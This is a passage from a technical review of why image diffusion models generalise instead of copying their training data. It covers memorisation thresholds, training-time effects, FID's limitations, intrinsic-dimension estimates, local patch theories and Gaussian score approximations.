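Each network size had a fitted critical training-set size. When the training set was a quarter of that size, about half of the outputs were copies of training images, and when it was just above that size, none were. For much larger sets, model information fell as 1/n towards a floor that reflects random variation between training runs and the bias of the estimator. The linear denoiser behaves the same way. For standard Gaussian data and n above d, its model information and its KL divergence from the true distribution have the same formula.

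To test their law, they fitted it to the three smaller network sizes and predicted the behaviour of the largest one on 250,000 images. Model information was within 7% of the prediction, the image quality score was within 15%, and no output was a copy. The law thus extrapolates over a modest range in n. These experiments did not vary d, so they don't show how n must change with d.

### Time to learn and time to copy

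Whether a network copies also depends on how long it trains. The experiments in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* used U-Nets with 4 million parameters, trained on n greyscale 32×32 CelebA faces (d = 1,024), with n between 128 and 32,768. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever n was. Copies began to appear only after about 300n steps, which is 300,000 steps for n = 1,000 and about 10 million for n = 32,768. The two times are equal at n ≈ 330. Below this size, copying starts before the images are good. Above it, the network makes good new images for a period whose length grows linearly with n.

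In the paper's experiments, copying began later in proportion to n even when every training step used the entire training set. Each step was then one full pass, so the delay did not arise just because a larger set takes more steps per pass. Wider networks reached both stages sooner by the same factor, so the crossing point hardly changed between 1 and 16 million parameters.

A random-feature network shows where the two times come from. Because its loss is quadratic, gradient descent reduces the error independently along each eigenvector of a matrix of correlations between hidden units, in a time inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. When the network has many more hidden units p than training points n, and n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues form separate groups:

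- d large eigenvalues, whose values do not depend on n. The network learns along these directions quickly, and training and test error fall together.
- n smaller eigenvalues, about as many as there are training points. The time to learn along these directions grows as n/d, and doing so lowers the training error but raises the test error.

The remaining directions affect neither error. If training stops between the two times, the network has learned the part of the score that all training sets share and almost none of the part specific to its own training set.

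At a batch size of 512, 300n steps are about 150,000 passes through the data for every n above 512. Gu and colleagues gave every set the same number of passes and still found less copying on larger sets, so training time cannot fully explain their results. The limited capacity of the network must also play a part.

Stopping training as soon as a network's outputs look good may leave it without the deeper structure of the data. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained diffusion models on sequences from a random grammar, in which short-range rules are nested inside longer-range ones. The models learned the longer-range rules later in training, but still before they began to copy training sequences. Favero and colleagues recommend a stopping time that grows with n.

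### Tests against a known distribution

Nobody knows the true score of photographs, so several groups have instead used a distribution whose score they do know. In *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net on CIFAR-10 and treated its output distribution as the true one. They then trained student networks on 64 to 65,536 images drawn from this teacher.

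The teacher and student both generate images with the ODE sampler, so each turns a given noise vector into exactly one image. The error is the root-mean-square distance between the two images over 10,000 noise vectors, computed on features from a copy-detection network. Matching outputs that share the same noise is one way of pairing the two distributions, so this error is an upper bound on the W2 distance between them in the same features. Experiments on photographs cannot provide such a bound.

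As n grew, the students moved away from their training sets and towards the teacher. For ten networks with 0.9 to 55.7 million parameters, the error curves coincided when plotted against n divided by the square root of the number of parameters. The parameter count of a U-Net grows with the square of its width, so a network twice as wide needs twice as many images to reach the same error. Experiments with up to about a million ImageNet images showed the same scaling.

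The other studies partly agree. Pai and colleagues report a critical size roughly proportional to width, and in the random-feature theory of George and colleagues, copying stops when n exceeds the number of hidden units. Gu and colleagues found a steeper increase with width, while the crossing point in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* did not depend on width. That crossing point comes from comparing two training times, whereas the other thresholds come from training runs long enough for capacity to matter.

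Comparing the student with the known teacher also reveals errors that don't show up in the loss. A student trained on 4,096 images was closest to the teacher early in training and had failed to generalise by the end, after 500 passes through the data. With 65,536 images, the student's distance to the teacher fell, rose and then fell again, although both training and test loss fell throughout.

This setting favours the student in one respect, because the teacher is itself a U-Net and a student of similar design can represent its distribution closely. That may not be true for photographs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with 50,000 generated images and a student of the same design as the teacher. The two matched on 80% of noise vectors and differed noticeably on the rest.

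Tests on data whose exact score has an explicit formula are smaller. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues drew data from two low-dimensional Gaussians in d = 48 and found that the learned score approached the exact one as n grew, for every subspace dimension they tried. The random-feature experiments in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* used d = 100 and n from 400 to 3,200. After the fast stage of training, the squared score error per coordinate fell roughly as √(d/n). If this trend held in general, n would have to grow in proportion to d to keep the error per coordinate fixed, and in proportion to d³ to keep the total error fixed, compared with d² for the linear denoiser.

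*Probing the Geometry of Diffusion Models with the String Method* (2026) measures the relative score error for a mixture of two Gaussians at several values of the dimension d. It trains each network for 1,500d steps with 1,000 examples per step, so the number of examples grows linearly with d. The experiment tests whether that many examples give an accurate score, but it cannot show how few would be enough. Measuring sample complexity requires varying n and d independently against a known score, which none of these experiments does.

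### Observed set sizes and worst-case figures

The table compares the training set sizes in these experiments with the rate for smooth densities quoted by Wu and Cai, for a TV of 0.1, smoothness s = 2 and all constants set to 1.

| Work | Images | Network | Observed n | What happened at that n | Worst-case n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadkhodaie and colleagues | CelebA, 80×80, d at least 6,400 | U-Net, 7.6 million parameters | 100,000 per set | Two networks agreed | 10^3202 |
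| Kadkhodaie and colleagues | Bedrooms, 32×32, d at least 1,024 | Convolutional, 0.7 million | 20,000 per set | Two networks agreed | 10^514 |
| Gu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | U-Net | 1,000 | 90% of outputs were copies | 10^1538 |
| *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* | CelebA, greyscale, d = 1,024 | U-Net, 4 million | 330 | Good images began to appear before copies | 10^514 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Generated CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072 | U-Nets, up to 55.7 million | 65,536 | Outputs close to the teacher's | 10^1538 |

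Trained networks clearly do better than the exact empirical score, which *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* describes as failing on realistic data in many experiments. But the table does not show that they beat the worst-case rate by thousands of orders of magnitude, because its two columns give sample sizes for different goals. For d = 6,400 and n = 100,000, the worst-case rate gives a TV of 0.996. The experiment does not rule out that the face networks also have a TV of 0.996, which would match the rate exactly.

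### Total variation and score error on photographs

TV depends on all events, but an experiment can check only some of them. If a classifier tells generated images from real ones with 75% accuracy, TV is at least 0.5. A classifier that does no better than chance gives no upper bound on TV, because a better one might still succeed. An upper bound requires the densities themselves or an accurate estimate of the score error.

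The score error also cannot be measured for photographs, because the test loss includes the unknown loss of the best possible denoiser. If training and test loss match, the network has not overfitted, but its score may still be inaccurate. The required accuracy is also finer than a plot can show. Kadkhodaie and colleagues bound the KL divergence by the excess of the denoising error over the best possible one, divided by σ³ and integrated over the noise's standard deviation σ. Suppose an 80×80 greyscale image has pixel values between 0 and 1, and the best denoiser has a mean squared error of 0.001 per pixel at σ = 0.1. A network that is worse by 0.01 decibels, or 0.23%, has an excess error of about 0.015 summed over the pixels. Over a range in which σ changes by a factor of e, this adds about 1.5 to the KL bound. Pinsker's inequality then allows a TV of up to 0.86 from that range alone.

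### What the Fréchet distance leaves out

The usual quality score is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. With m and C for the mean and covariance of these features, the distance is

FID = ‖m_1 − m_2‖² + tr(C_1 + C_2 − 2(C_1 C_2)^(1/2)).

It depends on each distribution only through about 2.1 million numbers, and two very different distributions can share all of them.

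A program that returns random training images does well on FID. Its feature means and covariances are averages over n training images, so their errors fall as n^(−1/2), and FID, a squared quantity, falls as 1/n. The exponent does not depend on the number of pixels. A power law between FID and n therefore does not show that a network avoids the curse of dimensionality. Gu and colleagues confirm that FID is close to its best value when a network copies most of its training set.

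FID can also rank a network that copies its training images above one that has begun to generalise. In Pai and colleagues' experiments, FID improved with n while the networks were still copying, because a larger set of copies covers more of the data distribution. It got worse just after copying stopped, when the new images were blurred, and improved again only on larger sets. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that FID did not consistently track how close their students came to the teacher as n grew. The learned distribution in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* may therefore change between the two training times even though the FID curves are flat.

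### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between separately trained networks is stronger evidence than FID, because it rules out copying and shows that the outputs hardly depend on the training set. For a fixed noise vector, the expected squared distance between the outputs of two independently trained networks is twice the variance of the output over training sets. The rest of the error is bias, the distance between the average output and the correct one, which cancels when two networks are compared. Zhang, Huang and colleagues could measure both parts against their teacher, and found that larger n reduced the bias as well as the variance. A small variance at one value of n therefore does not mean that the bias has reached its final level.

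Even without bias, two models can agree closely while each has a large TV from the true density. Suppose the data are Gaussian with equal variance in all d = 6,400 directions, and two linear denoisers are trained on separate sets of 100,000 samples. By the formulas of Maillard and Goldt, their outputs from the same noise have an average cosine similarity above 0.97, so the pictures would look nearly identical. Yet each model has a KL divergence of about 100 from the truth, so its TV is practically 1. Someone who knew both models could tell from a single output which one produced it.

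Networks can also agree because they make the same errors, as linear denoisers trained on photographs would. Wang and colleagues find that the mean and covariance of the data alone account for much of the agreement between trained diffusion models.

More data may not remove a deep network's bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a U-Net on 100,000 images of a disk that varied in position, size and brightness, so the set had only five intrinsic dimensions. With constants set to 1, the theoretical rate for smoothness 2 in five dimensions gives about 1,000 samples for a W1 error of 0.1, so 100,000 images should be enough. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five directions in which the disk can change. The network kept these but also preserved noise in other directions, in wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background. The number of extra directions grew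 as the noise fell, so the network fell further behind the best denoiser at the noise levels where the score carries the finest detail.

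## Experiments on why trained networks beat the worst case

A network that minimised its training loss exactly would copy its training examples, so every diffusion model that makes new pictures has systematic errors in its score. On photographs, these errors do little visible harm. Researchers have attributed this to the low dimension of image data, the design of the networks, the networks' closeness to linear maps, random noise in the training targets and smoothing of the empirical score. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that it is still unclear how these effects interact. They suggest focusing less on why models avoid copying and more on what models learn before copying starts.

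### The dimension of image sets

The theorems for data on a k-dimensional set yield a sample size only once k is known. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between similar pictures. On a k-dimensional surface with locally even density, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^k, so the distances to the nearest neighbours reveal k. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, q neighbours of one point give the estimate

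1/k ≈ (1/(q − 1)) Σ_j log(T_q/T_j),

and Pope and colleagues average this over all points. In three dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically 0.46 times as far away as the tenth nearest. In 26 dimensions the factor is 0.92.

The table gives their estimates for 3 to 20 neighbours. The last two columns give the sample sizes needed for a W1 error of 0.1, calculated from the rates for low-dimensional data with constants set to 1 and the data scaled to a diameter of 1.

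| Images | Estimated k | Samples, no smoothness | Samples, smoothness s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 to 13 | 10^7 to 10^13 | 4,600 to 460,000 |
| CelebA | 9 to 26 | 10^9 to 10^26 | 22,000 to 10^10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 10^13 to 10^26 | 460,000 to 10^10 |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | 10^26 to 10^43 | 10^10 to 5 × 10^15 |

With s = 2 and the lowest estimate of k, the calculated sample size for CelebA is below the 100,000 faces at which two separately trained networks agreed. With the highest estimate, it is 100,000 times that number of faces. The exponent depends so strongly on k that whether the theorems can explain the experiments depends on whether k is estimated using 3 or 20 neighbours.

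Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of one dog breed from an image generator. They fixed all but ten of its 128 inputs at zero, so the true dimension was at most ten, and the estimates settled around ten. Real photographs pose a further problem because their neighbours are far apart. Among 50,000 points in 26 dimensions, the distance between neighbours is about 50,000^(−1/26) ≈ 0.66 times the width of the whole set. The estimate therefore describes the set only at a coarse scale, while the theorems assume the set is k-dimensional down to the noise level where generation stops. Sensor noise, for example, fills all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture but is too weak to change the distances between neighbours noticeably.

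Pope and colleagues tested whether k or d controls the number of examples a network needs by training classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures. At a fixed size of 32×32, pictures generated from more free inputs, from 16 to 128, took more training examples to reach a given test error. With 128 inputs, varying the size from 16×16 to 256×256 hardly changed the number of examples needed. This is evidence for the assumption about the data's support, but the resizing added no new detail, and telling two breeds apart requires far less information than generating them. On real pictures, datasets with a higher estimated k were generally harder to classify, with several exceptions when the training sets were small.

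### Local networks and patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the network instead of the data. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. They computed the function that minimises the training loss among all functions with this restriction. At pixel p, the score is

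Σ_i w_i (e^(−t) x_i(p) − x(p)) / σ_t²,

where the weight w_i is proportional to exp(−‖x(P) − e^(−t) x_i(P)‖² / (2σ_t²)) and P is the patch around p. The only difference from the empirical score is that the weights compare patches instead of whole pictures. Different parts of an output can therefore follow different training pictures.

Convolutional networks also apply the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. Adding this constraint extends the sum to patches from every position in every training picture. At the end of generation, each pixel then equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it.

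Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two pictures, one black and one white. With 3×3 patches, the outputs are black-and-white pictures in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. A 32×32 picture that wraps around at the edges allows about 4.9 million such stripe patterns.

The main effect on sample size is that the number of values in a patch replaces the dimension d, as in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*. With 50,000 pictures, a denoiser that sees only 3×3 colour patches collapses onto the training data at t = 0.30, while the full empirical score collapses at t = 2.5. If patches from all 1,024 positions counted as separate examples, the patch denoiser would collapse at t = 0.16. These numbers are only a rough guide because real patches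 overlap and neighbouring pixels are correlated.

Restricting the score to patches loses no accuracy at zero noise if each pixel is independent of the pixels outside its patch given the rest of the patch, because the derivative of the log-density with respect to that pixel then depends only on the patch. This is the factor structure in the theorem of Fan and colleagues. If distant parts of a picture depend on each other in ways this structure excludes, the local score has an error that more data cannot remove.

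Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on trained networks. They measured the patch size at each noise level and found that it shrinks during generation, to about five pixels or fewer at the end. They then ran the formula and the network from the same starting noise and compared the pictures by r², the share of pixel variance in the network's picture that the formula's picture explains. An r² of 1 means identical pictures. For purely convolutional networks on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and small faces, the best version of the formula had a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, areas more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing fixes the total number of legs.

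Agreement was lower for a U-Net with attention layers, which let every pixel influence every other. The median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the empirical score. Such networks often turned the patch mosaic into a coherent object against a smooth background. Even a purely convolutional U-Net did not always behave equivariantly. Its outputs on CelebA fitted the version of the formula that compares only patches at the same position, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

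*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar theory for discrete data, covering models that replace tokens with random ones. Locality and equivariance do not determine how models that mask tokens generalise, and for these the paper adds further heuristic constraints on architecture and training.

### Locality that comes from the data

Transformers have no built-in locality, yet diffusion models that use them also generate new pictures. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel in a U-Net and a transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks had similar local patterns, which resembled those of the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for the data's covariance.

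A calculation with two pixels shows why the Wiener filter is local. Suppose both pixels have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. At noise variance 1, the filter estimates the first pixel by giving weight 0.37 to its noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. At noise variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the first pixel's noisy value is now nearly exact. In photographs, correlation also falls with distance, so the filter uses a small region that shrinks as the noise decreases.

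To test whether the data determine the sensitivity pattern, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, in a random colour each time. This leaves the average picture unchanged but makes all pixels on the W vary together. A U-Net trained on these pictures became sensitive to the whole W at noise levels below the strength of the added signal, even though its convolutions are local. On centred faces, the sensitivity pattern also depended on the position of the output pixel and followed correlations between distant features such as the two eyes.

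In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the main role of the architecture is to capture locality already present in the data. This matters for sample complexity because a network without built-in locality must learn the pattern from examples, while a network with it need not. They trained their networks on the full CIFAR-10 set, so the experiments do not show whether a transformer needs more images than a convolutional network to learn the same pattern.

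They also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's measured patches with ones calculated from the Wiener filter, keeping only the pixels whose weight exceeds 2% of the largest. On CIFAR-10, this model had an r² of 0.59 against a U-Net without attention, compared with 0.41 for the plain Wiener filter and 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's model. Kamb and Ganguli report 0.90 for their model against their own networks, so r² depends heavily on which network the formula has to match and on the researchers' setup.

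In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) implemented all these methods in one framework and compared each with the same large network, using the same 1,000 starting noises. The table shows r² for CIFAR-10 and for 64×64-pixel images of human and animal faces.

| Denoiser | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical score | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
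| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Local patches, Kamb and Ganguli | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Local patches with equivariance, Kamb and Ganguli | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Patches from pixel covariance, Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Patches tuned to match a network, Niedoba and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

None of the patch models is much better than the Wiener filter by this measure, although some have a clearly lower squared error. The tuned model comes closest to the networks on CIFAR-10, but its patches and part of its data come from a trained network, so it describes what networks do without explaining how they learn it. Niedoba and colleagues also enlarged the set of pictures that the formula averages over. Adding flipped pictures or pictures generated by a diffusion model helped at every noise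 level. Other additions, such as shifted or rotated pictures, helped at low noise but became less useful or harmful as the noise grew. Lukoianov and colleagues found no benefit from adding shifted pictures. Equivariance therefore seems to describe simple convolutional networks well, but not image diffusion models in general.

### How much a Gaussian fit reproduces

The Wiener filter's r² of about 0.7 means that much of a large network's behavior follows from the mean and covariance of its training set. Li, Dai and Qu, in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* (2024), examined how this depends on the amount of data. They tested linearity by comparing a denoiser's output for a weighted sum of two noisy pictures with the same weighted sum of its outputs for each picture. The denoisers became more linear as the training set grew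 and the networks went from copying training pictures to generating new ones.

They then fitted a linear map to each trained denoiser and found that it was almost the same as the Wiener filter. But for networks that copied their training images, which they trained on as few as 68 faces, the best linear approximation was far from the Wiener filter, and neither described the network well.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the noise level. Li, Dai and Qu measure noise by its standard deviation σ on unshrunk data, which corresponds to t = ½ log(1 + σ²). For σ above 20 or below 0.1, the Gaussian fit differed from the network by less than 0.05 per pixel. Between these values, from about t = 0.005 to t = 3, the network was clearly nonlinear, and most of a picture's content forms in this range. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024)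 reports good agreement at moderate to high noise. The Kempner Institute's summary of the same line of work, *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, describes replacing the first 20 to 30% of sampling steps with the Gaussian formula without loss of quality.

The Gaussian fit also gives a reference value for the W1 errors in the theorems. As in the tests against a known teacher network, the root-mean-square distance between outputs that start from the same noise is an upper bound on W1. In the comparison by Niedoba and colleagues, the mean squared difference between the Wiener filter's outputs and the network's was 0.0545 per CIFAR-10 pixel value. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, that is a root-mean-square distance of about 13 per picture, or 0.12 when the data are rescaled to have diameter 1. Two trained networks differed by at most 0.06 on the same scale.

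If the network is close to the true distribution, a fitted Gaussian almost reaches a W1 error of 0.1, for which the manifold rate gives 10^10 samples at k = 26 and s = 2. Yet 50,000 images are easily enough to estimate the covariance of CIFAR-10 to this accuracy. The theorem is pessimistic partly because it also covers distributions that no Gaussian resembles. A W1 error of 0.1 is also too loose a target to distinguish a good image model from a poor one, since the Wiener filter's images are oversaturated and look quite different from photographs.

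Near-linearity is relevant to the assumption about network size because a linear denoiser has about d² parameters per noise level, or 9.4 million at d = 3,072, and needs a number of samples polynomial in d. If the nonlinear part needed similarly few parameters, the theorems on parameter counts would explain the networks' success. These experiments do not measure the size of the nonlinear part, and they compare formulas with networks rather than with the true score.

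### Noise in the training target

The random target of denoising score matching equals the empirical score only on average. Vastola (2025) proposed that this randomness prevents networks from fitting the empirical score, an effect called generalisation through variance. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, tested the idea for flow matching, where the target is the difference between a data point and a noise vector.

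They measured the angle between this random target and its exact average over the training set. For two-dimensional data, the two differed during much of generation. For CIFAR-10, they were almost parallel once the signal made up a fifth of the mixture of signal and noise, which corresponds to t ≈ 1.4. After that, the target barely varies around its average.

In high dimension, one can tell which training picture a noisy picture came from. This is the collapse that Biroli and colleagues describe. Two pictures whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5 are typically about 39 apart. At t = 1.4 the noise is four times as strong as the signal, yet the source of a noisy picture still gets about e^(39²/32) ≈ e^48 times the weight of another typical picture. The training set has 50,000 ≈ e^11 pictures, so the source dominates the average. Bertrand and colleagues confirmed the role of dimension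 by varying the resolution of one set of photographs. The random target aligned with the average earlier for larger pictures.

They also trained networks directly on the exact average, which removes the randomness from the targets. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, these networks did about as well as those trained on random targets, and sometimes better. This is strong evidence that target noise is not what makes image models generalise, though it may still matter for low-dimensional data. It also supports the theorems' simplification of treating target noise only as something that training has to average out.

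To find which noise levels matter, Bertrand and colleagues generated pictures by following the exact empirical formula up to some point and a trained network from there on. If they switched to the network by t ≈ 1.4, the pictures were as new as those from the network alone. If they switched at t ≈ 0.6 or later, the pictures were almost the same as the training pictures that the empirical formula alone would have produced. Whether a picture is new therefore depends on the network's errors at high noise, not on its errors near the end of generation.

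Bertrand and colleagues attribute these errors to limited capacity. Their network had 34 million parameters and began to produce clearly new pictures at about 3,000 training examples, which contain only 9 million pixel values. The parameter count alone therefore does not explain why new pictures appear at that point, and training time probably also matters, as in the experiments of *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*.

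### Smoothing the empirical score

A network that cannot change its output abruptly between nearby inputs may learn a smoothed version of the empirical score. Lukoianov and colleagues note that the loss permits this because, at low noise, the noisy copies of training images occupy small, separate regions, and the training data hardly constrain the network between them.

Smoothing the score differs from smoothing the data distribution. Suppose the training set is 100 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 0.063 apart. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the training points gives new points, but they typically lie about 0.03 off the circle. At low noise, the empirical score at x points to the nearest training point. Smoothing the score means averaging it over Gaussian shifts of x with the same standard deviation. The pulls towards neighbouring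 training points along the circle then nearly cancel, while the pull towards the circle remains. The sampler's outputs therefore cover the whole circle and lie only about 0.0006 inside it.

On a flat subspace, the part of the score that points back to the subspace is linear in x, so averaging it over symmetric shifts leaves it unchanged and the outputs stay exactly on the subspace. This agrees with the theorem in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, by Shen, Hsieh and He, that coarse scores capture the geometry of the data without the fine detail of the density. Smoothing thus relies on the data having a low-dimensional, gently curved support, not on the density being smooth.

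The benefit shrinks as k grows, because the shifts must be about as long as the distance between neighbouring training points. On a k-dimensional sphere of radius 1, shifts of length r pull the outputs inwards by about r²/2. At k = 26 and n = 50,000, r is about 0.66 with constants set to 1, so the outputs would lie about 0.22 inside the sphere. This error falls as n^(−2/k), faster than the n^(−1/k) of a copied training set, but the number of samples needed for a given error still grows exponentially with k. Smoothing also connects clusters that should stay separate. Lukoianov and colleagues cite work by Aithal and colleagues that traces some hallucinations of diffusion models to this interpolation.

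Trained networks do not follow this account exactly. The U-Net trained on disks retained noise in directions that lead away from the data set, which smoothing along the set would not produce. The switching experiment of Bertrand and colleagues also indicates that smoothing only at the low noise levels near the end of generation, as in the circle example, would come too late to explain most of the novelty in generated images.
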